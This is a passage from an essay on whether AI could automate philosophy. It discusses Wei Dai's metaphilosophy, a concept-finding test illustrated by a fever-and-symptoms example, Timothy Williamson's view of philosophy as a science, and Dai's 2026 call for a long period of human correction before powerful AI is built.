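Another reader of Dai's 2019 post thought Dai had misunderstood what philosophers are good at. This reader said they ask questions and cut manageable pieces out of large questions for scientists to study, but are terrible at finding answers. Somebody objected that philosophers propose plenty of answers and only fail to convince each other. A third reader suggested that people feel confused when they have mixed up two things, and then look for a simpler way to separate them.

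AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* (2024), an essay written for a competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, proposes an algorithm based on a similar idea. It describes the central task of philosophical reasoning as finding a good set of concepts for some part of the world. Good concepts divide a subject into parts that people can study separately, as chemists study molecules and economists study prices.

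The essay borrows a test for good concepts from the AI safety researcher John Wentworth. Suppose L₁, L₂ and so on are detailed facts about something, and H is a proposed concept that summarises it. H is a good summary if, once you know H, none of the detailed facts tells you anything more about the others:

P(L₁, L₂, … | H) = P(L₁ | H) × P(L₂ | H) × …

Yudkowsky's "blegg" worked this way. Once you knew an object was a blegg, its colour gave no further information about its shape.

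A medical example shows how a program could use the test. Suppose 100 children have fevers, and doctors treat them all as having one illness when there are actually two. Half the children have illness X, which causes a rash in 80 per cent of cases and a cough in 20 per cent. The other half have illness Y, which causes a rash in 20 per cent of cases and a cough in 80 per cent.

| | Children | Rash | Cough | Both |
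|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illness X | 50 | 40 | 10 | 8 |
| Illness Y | 50 | 10 | 40 | 8 |
| All fevers | 100 | 50 | 50 | 16 |

Half the children have a rash and half have a cough. If the two symptoms were unrelated, you would expect 25 children to have both, but only 16 do. A child with a rash is therefore less likely to have a cough, so "fever" is a poor summary. If you divide the children by illness, the connection disappears. Among the 50 with X, you would expect 80 per cent of 20 per cent, or 8 children, to have both symptoms, and 8 do.

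A program could try many ways of dividing the children and keep those that pass the test. The essay suggests that philosophers do something similar, testing concepts partly at random against many examples. They must also have shortcuts, because there are too many possible concepts to try them all. Nobody knows what these shortcuts are, so the account leaves out much of what a programmer would need.

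Somebody also has to choose which facts to start with. If the doctors had recorded only the children's temperatures and surnames, the program would probably never have found the two illnesses. The essay treats this choice as an open problem and suggests looking for collections of facts that have a good summary.

Ethics is harder still. The program might find that acts that cause harm deliberately differ in many ways from acts that cause it as a side effect. This would be a useful distinction in human behaviour, but someone would still have to decide whether it makes one kind of act worse.

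### Philosophy as one more science

Timothy Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, thinks philosophy is much less unusual than most people believe. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (April 2026) describes his view and what it would mean for AI. Williamson considers philosophy a science, though not a natural one, that differs from other sciences no more than they differ from each other and advances through small contributions from thousands of researchers. If he is right, AIs that can automate the other sciences should also be able to automate philosophy, and large numbers of them could work on parts of a problem at once.

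The abstract for a talk called *Must Do "Must Do Better" Better* (2025) summarizes Williamson's advice as preferring precision to profundity, using formal models that make testable predictions, and respecting what other disciplines have found. A program that followed this advice would spend much of its time building models.

A simplified version of one of his models shows how this can work. You look at a tree that is 20 metres tall, and your eye is accurate to within 2 metres. The model's only rule is that you know something about the tree's height exactly when it would still be true at every height within 2 metres of the real one. You therefore know that the tree is no taller than 22 metres, because this is true at every height from 18 to 22.

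To know that you know this, you would also have to know it at each of those heights. But if the tree were 21 metres tall, the rule would have to cover heights up to 23, and you wouldn't know that it was no taller than 22. So in the real case you know something without knowing that you know it.

A program could work this out instantly and test thousands of other rules. Philosophers would have to decide whether the result revealed something surprising about knowledge or showed that the rule was wrong. Some have always found it obvious that if you know something, you can know that you know it. Physicists can often settle such a conflict by measuring something, but philosophers have to weigh the appeal of the model against the intuition, which raises the same problem that Thagard's program had with its weights.

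Commenters found other differences between philosophy and the sciences. Williamson thinks that philosophers study things themselves and not just words or concepts, just as ornithologists study birds and not the word "bird". One reader found it much harder to separate the part-whole relation from our concept of it than to do the same for birds. Another pointed out that physicists can agree on definitions and move on, while philosophers also have to study how people form categories, and must use categories to do it.

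Solomonoff induction is an imperfect formal account of science, and logic and set theory do something similar for mathematics. A commenter raised the further objection that nothing remotely comparable exists for philosophy, and asked why people understand philosophy so much less well if it is just another science. Another reader replied that philosophy is a kind of thinking, and nobody has a formal account of thinking either.

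The post's author thinks Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson, but isn't very confident. Dai wrote in 2023 that the methods people use in science and philosophy don't look very similar, so it would be suspicious if the same AI methods worked equally well for both. Williamson's view would be easier to believe if AIs that had become much better at science had also begun to settle disputes in philosophy.

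### Perhaps there is no correct method

All these proposals assume that some ways of doing philosophy are better than others. In September 2023, Dai wrote in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* that he wasn't making much progress alone and wondered why almost nobody else was working on the problem. A commenter called Connor suggested that there may be no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences, and that people may just make up ways of doing it from their starting assumptions and surroundings.

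Connor contrasted this with computation. In the 1930s, mathematicians proposed several very different definitions of what a machine could calculate that turned out to be equivalent. Their equivalence is strong evidence that they describe something real. Nobody has found anything similar in philosophy, where different methods tend to support different conclusions.

Dai called Connor's suggestion "definitely a possibility" and wished more people would study it. He still wanted a theory of how philosophical reasoning ought to work, because he thought humans do a lot of bad philosophy and often can't recognise good philosophy. As an example, he cited how many philosophers would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But this is a sign of bad philosophy only if taking both boxes is wrong, and those philosophers could just as easily cite his rejection of their answer as bad philosophy.

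One commenter proposed a way to start without a complete theory. People could use a rough theory of how to reason well to improve their philosophy, then use the improved philosophy to revise the theory. Programmers often do something similar when they use an old version of a compiler, the program that translates code for a computer, to build a better version. However, programmers can test each new compiler by running the programs it produces, and philosophers would need some other way to tell whether a revision was an improvement.

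Connor thought they should look for it in practical work. He believed people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning unless they regularly test their ideas against reality, and he expected to learn more philosophy by building a company than by thinking alone. Dai asked which philosophical questions this would answer. Connor replied that practical experience had helped him understand his own values and how to make decisions. Experience may help with those, but a successful company wouldn't show whether the happiness in identical runs of a program adds up.

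Even if no method is correct, people may still care which one an AI uses. Another commenter thought Connor's view made the work more urgent. A clever AI might find the right answer without help if there is one, but if there isn't, people need to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before they hand the job over.

### Dai's position in 2026

Dai's interview with Forethought covered whether AIs' philosophical and strategic ability will inevitably lag dangerously behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) emphasized human failings at least as much. He argued that people are too flawed to build extremely powerful AI safely, supervise it, or serve as the model for its values. Among other things, they have no workable moral theory, overestimate their own philosophical ability, and fall for flattery and plausible arguments. In his view,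 they don't know how to fix many of these problems even in principle, because they don't understand what philosophy is.

He therefore wanted a long period of correction before anyone built such an AI. He chose the word "correction" because "pause" doesn't specify what to do with the time, and "long reflection", a phrase already in use, suggests that people only need more time to think. Correction might also fail. His main hope was that people, who have "seemingly, mysteriously" made progress over a very long period, might continue to do so if nobody gains the power to stop them permanently. This repeats his 2019 advice to protect a revising machine that you can't take apart and let it run.

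One reader thought changing incentives could explain moral progress. Machines have made it cheaper to do without slaves, and cameras have given public figures more reason to behave well. People who say they oppose cruelty to animals still pay for it, which suggested to the reader that their values hadn't changed much. If that is right, protecting people's freedom to argue may not be enough to sustain moral progress, which could stop or reverse when the incentives change.

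Another commenter worried that the order in which people learn things could determine the conclusions they reach. Someone who studies Western philosophy before Eastern philosophy may disagree with someone who does the opposite, even if both remember everything perfectly. The commenter suggested never pursuing any set of values too hard, and starting with changes that almost everyone accepts, such as ending poverty.

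The philosopher Toby Ord, who had helped develop the idea of a long reflection, agreed with much of Dai's post and saw the two ideas as parts of the same thing. He thought the process might ideally take thousands of years. But he wasn't sure how "humans are bad at philosophy" could be a meaningful statement. You can say someone is bad at chess because other players beat them, but it isn't clear what the equivalent would be for a whole species.

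They also disagreed about what should come first. Ord wanted people to deal with the immediate dangers to humanity and then think things through. Dai thought people couldn't be secure until they had corrected most of their flaws, because those flaws could send the process permanently in the wrong direction near the start. Ord expected such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them, and pointed out that philosophy had made progress for three thousand years without a formal plan. This record is less reassuring about the traps Dai feared, because people who had settled permanently on a wrong answer would probably also believe they had made progress.
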